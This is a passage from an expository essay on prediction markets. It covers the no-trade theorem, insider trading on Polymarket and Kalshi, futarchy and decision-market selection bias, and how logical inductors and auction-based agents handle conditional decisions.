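The rule is too weak, though, because it applies to each sentence separately. Suppose a trader fixes the price of φ at 20 cents, ψ at 30 cents and "φ or ψ" at 80 cents, and never changes them. A rival can buy one share each of φ and ψ for 50 cents and sell one share of "φ or ψ" for 80. Whenever the rival has to pay out on the share it sold, at least one of the two it bought pays a dollar. The rival gains at least 30 cents each time and can repeat the trade without limit. A satisfactory definition would have to rule out every such combination of prices,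 including those that depend on logical relations nobody has proved yet.

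## Markets with only informed traders

A manipulator's losses give other people a reason to trade. Insiders, who know something important about a bet that the public doesn't, discourage others from trading, since anyone who trades with them can expect to lose. In theory, a market made up only of well-informed people may have no trade at all.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information can't by itself cause a bet if four conditions hold:

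1. Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
2. Before the information arrives, nobody can gain from trading for other reasons, such as insurance. Earlier trading may have used up all such gains.
3. Traders agree on how to interpret evidence. They may start with different opinions about an event, but they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event happened, and if it didn't.
4. When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved accepts it. They all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on.

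Under these conditions, traders are at best indifferent to any trade they could agree on. If they dislike risk even slightly, they don't trade.

The proof looks at the trade from before the information arrived. Suppose that in some circumstances everybody would knowingly accept a trade and somebody would expect to gain from it. They could then have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose, and the agreement would have benefited somebody at nobody's expense. The second condition says that no such agreement was available. (The third rules out gains from side bets on the evidence itself.)

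Milgrom and Stokey give an example with a signal numbered from 1 to 5. Suppose Erin can buy two shares of a sentence S from Frank at 50 cents each, so she gains $1 from him if S is true and loses $1 to him if it is false. Erin and Frank each have only partial knowledge of the signal.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and S true | Chance of this signal and S false | Erin knows it is | Frank knows it is |
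|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the signal is 3, Erin knows it is 3 or 4 and gives S a probability of two thirds. Frank knows it is 2 or 3 and gives S a probability of one third, so both would like to bet.

But if the signal were 1, Frank would know that S was probably true and would refuse. So if Erin knows that the signal is 1 or 2, and Frank accepts, it must be 2. S is then probably false, and Erin should refuse. Similarly, Erin would refuse at 5, so Frank should refuse when he knows that the signal is 4 or 5. At signal 3, Erin can't rule out a 4, but Frank would refuse at 4, so the bet can only go ahead at 3, where S is as likely to be true as false. Frank reaches the same conclusion. Each seemed to have odds of two to one in their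 favour, but that advantage disappears once they consider why the other is willing to bet.

The price can still change without trade. Milgrom and Stokey prove that some prices reflect everyone's information and leave nobody wanting to trade. If S cost 50 cents before the signal, these prices are 80, 25, 50, 75 and 20 cents for signals 1 to 5. The theorem doesn't explain how the market would reach these prices. Milgrom and Stokey ask how information gets into prices if informed traders don't trade, and say that only a model of how prices form could answer this. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) criticises them for assuming that traders draw all the right conclusions from prices instead of supplying such a model.

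People trade on real exchanges because they don't meet these conditions. Gamblers enjoy risk, companies want insurance, and many people interpret the same poll differently or never ask why somebody is betting against them.

### How insiders widen the spread

Even with some noise traders, a market can fail if there are too many insiders. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market maker who quotes an ask price, at which customers can buy one share, and a bid price, at which they can sell one. Competition keeps the market maker's average profit at zero. Insiders buy only when the share is worth more than the ask and sell only when it is worth less than the bid, so the market maker loses on every trade with them, a problem called adverse selection. The market maker can't tell who is an insider, so it must recover the losses from everybody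 else by setting the ask above the share's average value and the bid below it.

Their equations give a simple result for a share that is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. Suppose insiders know which it will pay. The other customers have private reasons for trading, such as insurance or fun, and each values the share at some amount between $0 and $1, with all amounts equally likely. They buy if that amount is above the ask and sell if it is below the bid.

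Suppose 20 out of every 100 customers are insiders and the ask is 62.5 cents. On average, ten insiders buy, and each costs the market maker 37.5 cents. Of the 80 other customers, 30 buy, and each pays 12.5 cents more than the share's average value. The market maker loses $3.75 to the insiders and gains $3.75 from the others, so it breaks even.

| Insiders among customers | Bid | Ask | Other customers who trade |
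|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 cents | 56 cents | 89% |
| 20% | 37.5 cents | 62.5 cents | 75% |
| 30% | 29 cents | 71 cents | 57% |
| 40% | 17 cents | 83 cents | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | $1 | none |

A wider spread reduces the market maker's loss on each insider but also drives away the other customers, whose trades cover those losses. When insiders make up 50 per cent of traders, no spread covers the losses and trade stops.

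Longshots are more vulnerable to insiders. Suppose a share has a 10 per cent chance of paying $1 and the other customers value it at between 0 and 20 cents. By the same equations, the market maker cannot break even at any ask price once more than about 13 per cent of customers are insiders. An insider who buys a winning share for 15 cents gains 85 cents, and the market maker needs many small overpayments from other customers to cover that loss.

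Glosten and Milgrom point out that once a market closes, it stays closed until the insiders' information comes out some other way. Insiders would have revealed that information by trading, but they can't trade, so the market maker has no reason to narrow the spread. If trade continues, the market maker learns something from each purchase or sale, and the spread narrows over time. The market never closes if the customers who aren't insiders will trade at any price.

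In the simulations in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers' profits tended to rise with the proportion of informed trading. Market makers did badly when a small group of informed traders caused sudden reversals in a price that had drifted far from the true value.

### Who pays for the information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related problem in 1980. If research costs money and prices already reflect everything anyone could discover, nobody can recover the cost of research by trading, so nobody does any. But then prices can't reflect what research would have discovered. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for the people who correct them to recover the cost of their research, and someone must lose money on the other side of their trades.

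On Polymarket, the general crowd's losses pay for skilled traders' profits, according to a study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues. One of its authors says in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that it covers 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion in trading. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) summarises the study's finding that about 3 per cent of accounts, active in 78 markets each on average, move prices towards the right values, mostly by analysing public information faster or better. The general crowd does about 70 per cent of the trading and supplies almost no information.

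Mowshowitz likewise says that anyone who wants to start a market needs "suckers at the table". These can be gamblers, fans who back their own team on principle, or airlines that want protection against a rise in oil prices. Gelman, in *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"*, quotes an essay by Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish that attributes the small size of most prediction markets to a shortage of such people. They argue that savers stay away because the average bettor doesn't make money, and that gamblers prefer bets that settle within hours. Early in 2024, bettors on the British exchange Betfair had about £12 million at stake on the US presidential election, about as much as on one cricket match. Without savers and gamblers, the remaining traders are experts, who are reluctant to bet when they have only one another to bet against.

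Noise traders can also make prices worse. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that a small market might therefore do better without them, although traders would then profit less from gathering information.

A sponsor can replace the noise traders by paying for a market maker that accepts a limited loss, such as one using Hanson's logarithmic rule. The sponsor knowingly makes bets that are unfavourable on average, so the experts can all expect to gain, and the no-trade theorem no longer applies. But Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that many sponsors will come forward. Anyone can read a public price for free, and paying a whole crowd of traders may cost more than hiring one good analyst.

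### Insiders on Polymarket and Kalshi

Mowshowitz thinks hidden information destroys most markets. Gamblers could once bet on who would win the first season of the television show *Survivor*, but that market disappeared after the production crew, who knew the result, found out about it. In sports betting, trading stops when a key player may be injured and resumes once everybody knows the player's status, whether the news is good or bad.

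Recent cases on the large exchanges have been less destructive. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026, the day of the strike. They bought some shares for as little as 10 cents. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17 per cent chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. Another account made $485,000 by betting $38,500 on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

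In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about a covert operation to place bets. Macey and Enriques call this the first American criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. The soldier allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts about Maduro (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). A month later, prosecutors charged a Google engineer who allegedly made $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished search rankings. In October, Kalshi was examining several small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, though insider trading is only suspected (ABC 10 News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*, 2026).

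The frequency of insider trading is much harder to estimate. Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 suspicious account-market pairs, of which 69.9 per cent made money. That rate is weak evidence of insider trading, because people who buy shares at 75 cents should win about 75 per cent of the time without any secrets. Macey and Enriques report that, at the prices these accounts paid, 74.35 per cent of the positions should have been on the winning side, and 75.03 per cent were. The most suspicious positions provide better evidence, since together they made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the rest made $52.8 million less. Even so, some of the traders behind the most suspicious positions may have been good analysts rather than insiders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues used stricter tests and identified 967 likely insiders, who accounted for about 0.2 per cent of trading and appeared in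 6 per cent of markets.

Trading continued despite these cases. Quartz reports that people traded over $529 million in Polymarket contracts on the timing of the strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts $8 billion traded in markets with a high risk of insider trading, and reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52 per cent of the time. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, trade continues if insiders are a small enough minority, and the suspected insiders' $1.2 million was tiny compared with the total. But these sums don't show how many people stayed away, or how much more they would have bet in a market they trusted. The exchanges seem worried. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, and ABC News headlined its report on the exchanges' efforts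 to curb insider trading *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Macey and Enriques think the exchanges should tolerate informed trading unless the trader breaks a duty to keep the information secret. A stock market raises money for companies and holds people's savings, so a wide spread does real harm there. A prediction market's only useful product is its price, and a trader with better information improves it. They accept that insiders widen spreads and deter some people, but consider this a smaller harm.

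Mowshowitz agrees that each insider trade makes the price more accurate, but argues that the market can lose outsiders' analysis. If outsiders assume that a price that looks wrong to them reflects something they don't know, they stop correcting it.

The known cases offer little evidence that insider trading informs the public. Macey and Enriques note that the bets on Maduro's capture had no noticeable effect on the price, so the trader profited while the public learned almost nothing. Contracts on a strike on Iran still traded at only 17 cents about an hour before the news. Insiders make the most money when the price doesn't move while they are buying, so people with a secret and a deadline have a strong reason to trade quietly. The skilled 3 per cent of traders, who trade repeatedly on public information, seem to contribute far more to accuracy, and insiders might drive them away.

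### Traders that can't refuse

The no-trade theorem is about people who can turn down a bet. A trader in LIA is only a rule for placing orders, so it has no attitude to risk, no need for insurance, and no choice about taking part. It also need not infer anything from a rival's willingness to trade. In the earlier market with two traders, A buys a quarter of a share from B at 55 cents every time, regardless of why B is selling.

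A more careful program might simulate a rival on the list and place no order whenever the two would be on opposite sides. But the list also includes programs that make the same forecasts without this precaution, so the careful program gives up only its own influence on the price.

Adverse selection disappears for a different reason. Suppose every trader in the firm knows that a sentence is true, and each buys at any price below $1, but buys less as the price approaches $1. If Glosten and Milgrom's market maker faced only insiders, it would quote a bid of $0 and an ask of $1, and an onlooker would learn nothing from those quotes. MarketMaker would set the price close to $1, where the firm orders almost nothing. In the earlier example with trader 10 as the only buyer, if that trader first ordered on day 30, MarketMaker would have to set the price at 99.9 cents or higher.

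Glosten and Milgrom's market maker must quote a price before it knows who will accept. MarketMaker receives the firm's orders before it sets a price, so it needs neither a spread nor uninformed traders to cover its losses.

LIA therefore provides an answer to Milgrom and Stokey's question of how information gets into prices without trade. The price depends on what traders would order at other prices, and nobody has to carry out those orders. Individual traders may still buy from one another, but the firm as a whole need not trade. But MarketMaker would set the same price if trader 10 were a fool who bought every sentence. It can't distinguish an informed trader from a fool until bets settle and the fool loses money.

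LIA's list includes countless foolish programs, but they have at most $2 to lose. On a real exchange, research would stop once the losing traders had left. In LIA, well-informed programs keep placing orders even when their expected profit is gone, because they aren't charged for computation. The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox therefore doesn't arise. Whoever runs LIA must supply the computing power to simulate every trader, useful or not, much as a sponsor pays for research in a subsidised market.

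### If traders had to pay for computation

The paradox returns if traders must pay for their computations with the money they hold in the market. In the earlier market with two traders, A's and B's forecasts of 80 and 30 per cent give a price of 55 cents. Suppose 75 per cent of the sentences in the series are true, and a third trader, C, can discover this only by paying for a computation on each sentence. C then orders s × (0.75 − p) shares, where s measures how heavily C trades.

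| s | Price | C's average gain per sentence, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 cents | none |
| 2 | 65 cents | 2 cents |
| 8 | 71 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 18 | 73 cents | 0.7 cents |

C can gain at most 2 cents a sentence. If the computation costs more than that, C doesn't do it, and the price stays 20 cents too low. If it costs 1 cent, C can afford to bring the price to about 72 cents, but no closer to 75. Several traders who all did the computation would share the gains, so they could afford even less computation.

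Once B, who loses on average, runs out of money, only A's forecast of 80 per cent is left to bet against, and C can gain at most about 0.06 cents a sentence. That is less than the computation costs, so C stops paying for it and the price settles at 80 cents, which is 5 cents too high.

A small fixed charge would do less damage to the logical induction criterion than to this market. The criterion lets a trader buy any number of shares at the listed price, so a trader with a large enough budget could pay a cent, or even a dollar, for each sentence and still profit from a lasting mistake. A charge for every step of computation would do more damage. A strategy that takes n² steps on day n costs more to run each day, so the trader must keep raising its stakes to cover the charge. If bets settle quickly, it can do this by reinvesting its winnings, which grow exponentially. But if bets settle slowly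 enough, the costs grow faster than the winnings, and the prices of a whole series of sentences could stay wrong forever.

### Traders with private information

Demski also allows traders to have their own connections to the outside world, such as a camera. MarketMaker could still set safe prices, because its search works for any continuous orders, whatever information they are based on. A trader with a camera could not exploit the market, provided it submitted its orders before MarketMaker chose the prices.

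But other programs would no longer have the same knowledge, so they couldn't take over from a trader that goes bankrupt. If only one trader has a camera, the market loses the camera's information when that trader runs out of money. If that trader lies about what it saw, an honest program can't offset the lies, because no other program can see what it saw.

If such traders could also refuse bets, and reasoned about one another as Erin and Frank do, the no-trade theorem might apply to them. Someone would then have to pay them to take part. MarketMaker already provides such a subsidy by letting the firm make small gains, but these total less than $1 over all sentences and days.

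## When decisions depend on the prices

In most of the failures so far, the outcome of a bet did not depend on whether anyone read the price. But when a company hires whichever candidate the market favours, its decision determines which bets can settle. Nobody finds out how the rejected candidate would have done, so a wrong price for that candidate may never cost anyone money.

### Betting on each option

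Hanson proposed decision markets of this kind in 1999. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager opens a market for each. A share in A's market pays $1 if A gets the job and finishes on time, and nothing if A gets the job and is late. If the manager hires B, the exchange cancels every trade in A's market and returns the money. Hanson also proposed futarchy, which is government by such markets. Traders bet on an agreed measure of national welfare under each proposed policy, and the government adopts the policy whose market has the highest price.

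Ordinary shares can produce the same bets. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* shows this with the question of whether moving troops would lead to war. Suppose a trader buys one share of "the troops move and there is a war" and sells 0.6 shares of "the troops move". If the troops stay, both kinds of share are worthless. If they move, the trader gets 40 cents if there is a war and owes 60 cents if there isn't. This is a bet on war at 60 cents that lapses if the troops stay. It costs nothing to place when the price of the first share is 0.6 times the price of the second, so the conditional price of war is the first share's price divided by the second's.

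Conditional markets often attract even less trading than ordinary ones. Mowshowitz gives the example of a baseball game that may be rained out, where gamblers don't like to tie up money in a bet that may not count. If a conditional share is 10 cents too cheap but the manager has only a 5 per cent chance of choosing that option, the buyer gains half a cent on average and has to put up as much money as for any other bet. Prices are therefore least reliable for the options the manager is unlikely to choose, where correcting the price could do most to change the manager's mind.

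### Prices that reflect the reason for a choice

Even an accurate conditional price can lead to a bad decision. Dynomight's June 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that a conditional price estimates what to expect on learning that an option was chosen, which can differ from the effect of choosing it. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but this is partly because they tend to be richer and thinner. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D has at most a small effect.

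One of Dynomight's examples is a board that uses conditional markets to decide whether to fire the chief executive, when the chair may have a secret grudge. Suppose that firing the executive would add $2 to the share price whether or not the chair has a grudge. There is a 10 per cent chance that the chair has a grudge so bitter that they will damage the company, which would make the stock worth $60 instead of $100. A chair with a grudge fires the executive 80 per cent of the time, and any other chair does so 5 per cent of the time. If the executive is fired, the chance of a grudge rises to 64 per cent. The correct conditional prices are about $76 if the executive is fired and $99 if not, even though firing the executive would raise the share price.

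*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, had already made this objection with an example about a presidential election. Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says it arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and that information influences the decision. He recommends allowing trades by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and announcing the time of the decision just before it is made. Another remedy is to let the market make the decision.

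Dynomight replies that the bias can survive even then. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59 per cent chance that it is heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per share if it lands heads, and cancels bets on the other. If traders will learn which way B lands before the market closes, a share in B is worth almost $1 today, because they will get their money back if B always lands tails and win if it always lands heads. Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up this market, and traders bid B's price far above A's.

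In that experiment, the prices determined the choice only when the market closed, and by then they were right. But Dynomight also describes a version in which, each day, there is one chance in 30 that the market closes and one in 30 that everyone learns the truth about B. Suppose this market runs 1,000 times. In 500 cases, it closes first and flips B. In the other 500, the truth comes out first, and the market flips B only in the 295 cases where B always lands heads. The market therefore flips B 795 times and gets heads 590 times, so the correct conditional price is 74 cents. By the same calculation, B's price would be 62 cents even if B had only a 45 per cent chance of landing heads, so the market would still choose B over A.

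Hanson accepts that both versions bias the price. For the second, he suggests a separate market just before each possible decision, where the options are to flip A, flip B, or wait. This should work if the organisation can list the possible decision times and pay for enough trading at each.

### Profiting from the choice

Traders can also profit by steering the decision. In the hiring example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 per cent chance. The last expert to trade thinks the right figures are 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. If the expert trades honestly, the manager hires B, whose price was already right, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's price below 70 cents, the manager hires A and the expert profits from correcting A's price.

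Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100, the expert would gain $2.16 on average by moving A's price from 60 to 70 cents. To earn it, they lower the manager's chance of finishing on time by 10 percentage points. In an ordinary market, pushing a price to a false level costs money, but here the exchange cancels the dishonest bet and refunds it.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts can be the unique best strategy for every expert if and only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. To see why this is necessary, suppose the manager will certainly not hire B. Two experts who agree about A but disagree about B then expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly better off reporting their own opinion of B.

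Chen and colleagues also show that a small chance of hiring each developer is enough to keep experts honest if the payments are adjusted for it. The manager publishes the probability of hiring each developer, draws one at random using those probabilities, and divides the experts' payments by the probability of that choice. Suppose the favourite has a 99 per cent chance and the other developer 1 per cent. The payment for a correct forecast about the less likely developer is then 100 times as large, but the expert receives it only 1 per cent of the time. The expert expects $2.16 for correcting A's price whoever is the favourite. Pushing B's price from 80 down to 65 cents now costs the expert $5.42 on average, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

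The manager hires the worse developer 1 per cent of the time, which reduces the chance of finishing on time by only a tenth of a percentage point. The risk to the manager's budget is more serious. An ordinary market with b = 100 can lose up to $69, but this one can lose up to $6,931 if the manager hires a developer who had a 1 per cent chance of being hired. The possible loss grows without limit as the smallest hiring probability approaches zero.

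The theorem also requires that experts care only about their average payment and have no other interest in who gets the job. It covers one report at a time, so an expert who reports repeatedly might still mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that simultaneous reporting can replace the lottery, because no expert then knows which option will win.

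### Can futarchy work?

A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that decision markets themselves produce selection bias, even when the decision maker has no hidden information. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe a country builds such things only when times are good, approval signals a strong economy. Bets conditional on approval are then worth more, even if everyone knows the bull is a waste of money.

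Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad, and that the bull reduces welfare by 1. If the market approves the bull 80 per cent of the time when times are good and 20 per cent when they are bad, the correct conditional prices are 91 for approval and 68 for rejection. The price for approval is 23 higher, even though the bull lowers welfare by 1. Deciding 5 per cent of cases by a coin toss reduces the gap only to 21.8.

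This argument works only while approval is uncertain. Once approval is certain, it is no longer evidence about the economy, and the price for approval should fall to 79. The price for rejection should be 80. But if the market never rejects the bull, it cancels every bet on rejection, so the price for rejection can stay at 68 and the market keeps approving bulls. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept. That would help a great deal here, because some bets on rejection would settle and their price would rise to 80.

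Another remedy is to let bets stand only when a coin toss decided the policy. The prices then estimate the policy's effects, because the result of a coin toss does not depend on the economy. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this makes manipulation cheap. Suppose that a coin toss decides between two contractors 1 per cent of the time, and that the government otherwise picks the one with the higher price 80 per cent of the time. A bad contractor that bets enough to keep its own price higher wins the contract through the government's choice 79.2 per cent of the time, but its bets stand only the 0.5 per cent of the time that it wins the coin toss. It could therefore risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to gain.

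Larger stakes would remove this advantage. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes settling a market only 0.1 per cent of the time but multiplying the stakes by 1,000. An organisation could do this by buying insurance, or by opening 1,000 markets and cancelling all but one at random. Pushing the price would then cost a manipulator about as much, on average, as in an ordinary market, though a rich contractor might still pay that much.

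The essay about the bronze bull claims that no payout rule can both reveal the effects of policies and let anyone act on them. Dynomight proves a similar result for markets that always cancel bets when the final price is below a fixed level. But Chen and colleagues' payment rule is an exception to the broader claim. If the government approves the bull by a lottery with an 80 per cent chance in good times and 20 per cent in bad, dividing the payments by these probabilities makes good and bad times count equally. The prices become 79 and 80, and the government can use them to set the lottery's odds. The debate therefore seems to be more about whether anyone will pay for decision markets than whether they can work in principle. The payment rule does not solve the separate problem of outside interests.

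There is little evidence from real organisations. Ford ran conditional markets on whether customers would like possible new car features. Features whose prices fell below their starting level never attracted enough interest, yet traders kept paying for them. The essay suggests that traders may have taken Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was promising. But some of these features were never shown to customers, and Ford may have refunded bets on them, so the apparent losses may not have been real.

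### Conditional prices in a logical inductor

An agent could make decisions in the same way using the prices of a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ (Definition 4.7.1) as

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ)

if the first price is lower than the second, and 1 otherwise. The cap is necessary because an inductor may not yet have learned how "and" works for these sentences. If on day 17 it prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200 per cent.

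"Logical Induction" proves that the conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor whose axioms are the original ones plus ψ (Theorem 4.7.2, Closure Under Conditioning). All the guarantees for ordinary prices therefore apply to conditional prices. One can even start with an inductor without any axioms of arithmetic and get one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on its axioms, adding more each day.

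This guarantee is empty for the options an agent rejects. If ψ is the statement that the agent takes some option today, and the deductive process later shows that the agent did not take it, the original axioms contradict ψ. No plausible worlds remain, so no trader can make unlimited profits in them, and any prices meet the criterion.

Before the agent decides, small pricing errors can also make conditional prices unreliable. Suppose an option has a price of 0.02, meaning a 2 per cent chance that the agent takes it, and the joint price of taking it and getting a good result is 0.012. The conditional price is 0.012/0.02, or 0.6. If the joint price may be wrong by 0.005 in either direction, the correct conditional price could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. The table shows how the same error affects options the agent is more or less likely to take.

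| Price of the option | Joint price | Conditional price | Range if the joint price is off by up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1 |

Traders have little reason to correct such an error. If the conditional price is wrong by 0.25 and the agent takes the option 2 per cent of the time, a trader gains an average of half a cent per conditional share. The baseball gambler has the same problem, but in LIA it uses up a trader's budget rather than a person's patience.

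### A belief that no bet corrects

In a standard example, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note each day. It uses the conditional prices to estimate how much money it would get from each choice, then takes the note with the higher estimate. Ideally, it would learn to take the $10.

Suppose, however, that the first trader on LIA's list has most of the money, and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The agent then takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the five were correct and its bets about the ten are cancelled. If each day's bets settle before the next, the trader can repeat this every day, and the agent never takes the ten. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Garrabrant with pointing out that choosing by a logical inductor's expected values fails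 for this kind of reason.

The manipulators described earlier lost money to their rivals each time they distorted a price. Here, a rival who knows what the ten is worth can bet against the first trader, but those bets lapse too. Neither trader wins money from the other, so their starting influence, which depends on the programmer's list, can determine the agent's choice forever. Other logical inductors might lead the agent to take the ten, but the criterion does not require it.

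For the same reason, a trader can steer the agent's choice at no cost. A trader that understands one option better than the market does can push down the conditional prices of the alternatives, then profit when the agent takes the option the trader understands. LIA limits the trader's total profit but not the harm to the agent, because the trader can keep steering the choice after the profits have stopped.

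### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent try each option from time to time, for example by choosing at random on 1 per cent of days and following the prices on the rest. Some bets about the ten then settle, the first trader loses money on them, and the agent eventually takes the ten on nearly all the other days. Traders must not be able to predict which days are random, or they might bet honestly on those days and misprice the ten on the others.

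Exploration makes learning possible but slow. If the agent explores on 1 per cent of days and takes the ten on half of those days, a bet about the ten settles on one day in 200. The 7,150 rounds that trader 100 needed in an earlier example would then take about 1.4 million days.

The agent also keeps choosing at random on some days, even when it no longer needs the information this provides. With two notes, it takes the five on half of those days and loses an average of only 2.5 cents a day. But if one option is fatal and the agent picks it at random on 1 per cent of days, its chance of surviving 100 days is 37 per cent.

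A subtler problem is that an option may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it regularly. Suppose that on top of the note, the agent receives $100 times that day's market price of "the agent takes the five". An agent that almost always took the five would get about $104 a day. But the price is already fixed when the agent explores, so on any given day the ten is worth $5 more. The agent learns to take the ten, the price of "takes the five" falls to nearly nothing, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day or less. Exploration doesn't reveal the benefit of regularly taking the five, though decision theorists disagree about what a rational agent should do in problems like this.

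### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid conditional prices. In their theory, an agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite number of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. The theory doesn't define a reward for the options the agent rejects. For each decision, the agent also estimates the reward it will get.

The agent considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* must meet two conditions:

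1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose the five gives a reward of 0.5 and the ten a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the five and expects 0.5 meets the first condition. But one hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and since the ten always gives the promised reward, the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be 1, and by the first condition its average reward must approach 1. It therefore takes the ten in nearly every round.

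Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to construct such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round. It bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer bid high, but the allowances ensure it eventually gets another chance.

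The agent's estimate is the winning bid. A hypothesis that has won a bid can't have a negative balance in its account, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the sum of all allowances. That sum may grow without limit, but it must grow more slowly than the number of rounds so that the average overestimation goes to zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. They don't calculate how long a hypothesis must then wait to bid a given amount, but this follows from the formula. The table shows when a hypothesis that has never won an auction can first bid 0.5 under this allowance and under a more generous one that also meets their conditions.

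| | Allowance 1/(n × i²) | Allowance 1/(√n × i²) |
|---|---|---|
| Second hypothesis | 4 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Third | 51 rounds | 9 rounds |
| Fifth | about 150,000 rounds | 49 rounds |
| Tenth | about 3 × 10^21 rounds | about 660 rounds |
| Limit on average overestimation after a million rounds | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

If the advice to take the ten were tenth on the list, the agent with the smaller allowance would in practice never get to it. A generous allowance speeds up learning but also lets bad hypotheses buy control more often. As with LIA, the conditions alone put no limit on how long the agent may take to learn anything.

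### Which problems the auction removes

The auction removes self-confirming beliefs about untaken options, at least in the long run and for hypotheses on the list. No bets lapse, because a hypothesis bids only on the option it recommends and pays only if the agent takes that option. It also can't profit by underrating the other options, because it gains only if it wins the auction and its option yields more than it bid.

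This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, which requires experts to have a reason to be honest about every option at once. In the auction, each hypothesis makes a claim about only one option. The auction also needs no lottery, since the allowances ensure that the agent tests each rejected hypothesis again and again. These tests can become rarer over time, so the average reward lost to exploration can approach zero. But the agent must be able to survive the tests, and if a hypothesis predicts a high reward for a fatal option, the first test may kill the agent.

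A hypothesis can still earn money in ordinary rounds and spend it on false bids when a decision matters, like the forecaster who was honest for 16 rounds and then lied. If it bids 0.5 and delivers 0.6 for 100 rounds, it earns 10. It can then bid 1 and deliver nothing for ten rounds. Competition reduces this danger, since a rival that bid 0.6 and had enough money would have outbid it in the first 100 rounds.

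The theory also doesn't separate the effect of an option from the circumstances in which the agent takes it. Options are valued by the rewards that follow them, as in evidential decision theory, so Dynomight's complaint about conditional prices applies here too. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 if the environment predicts that the agent will choose the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the second therefore gets nothing. Their agent learns to take the first almost every time, without having to work out what it would have got otherwise.

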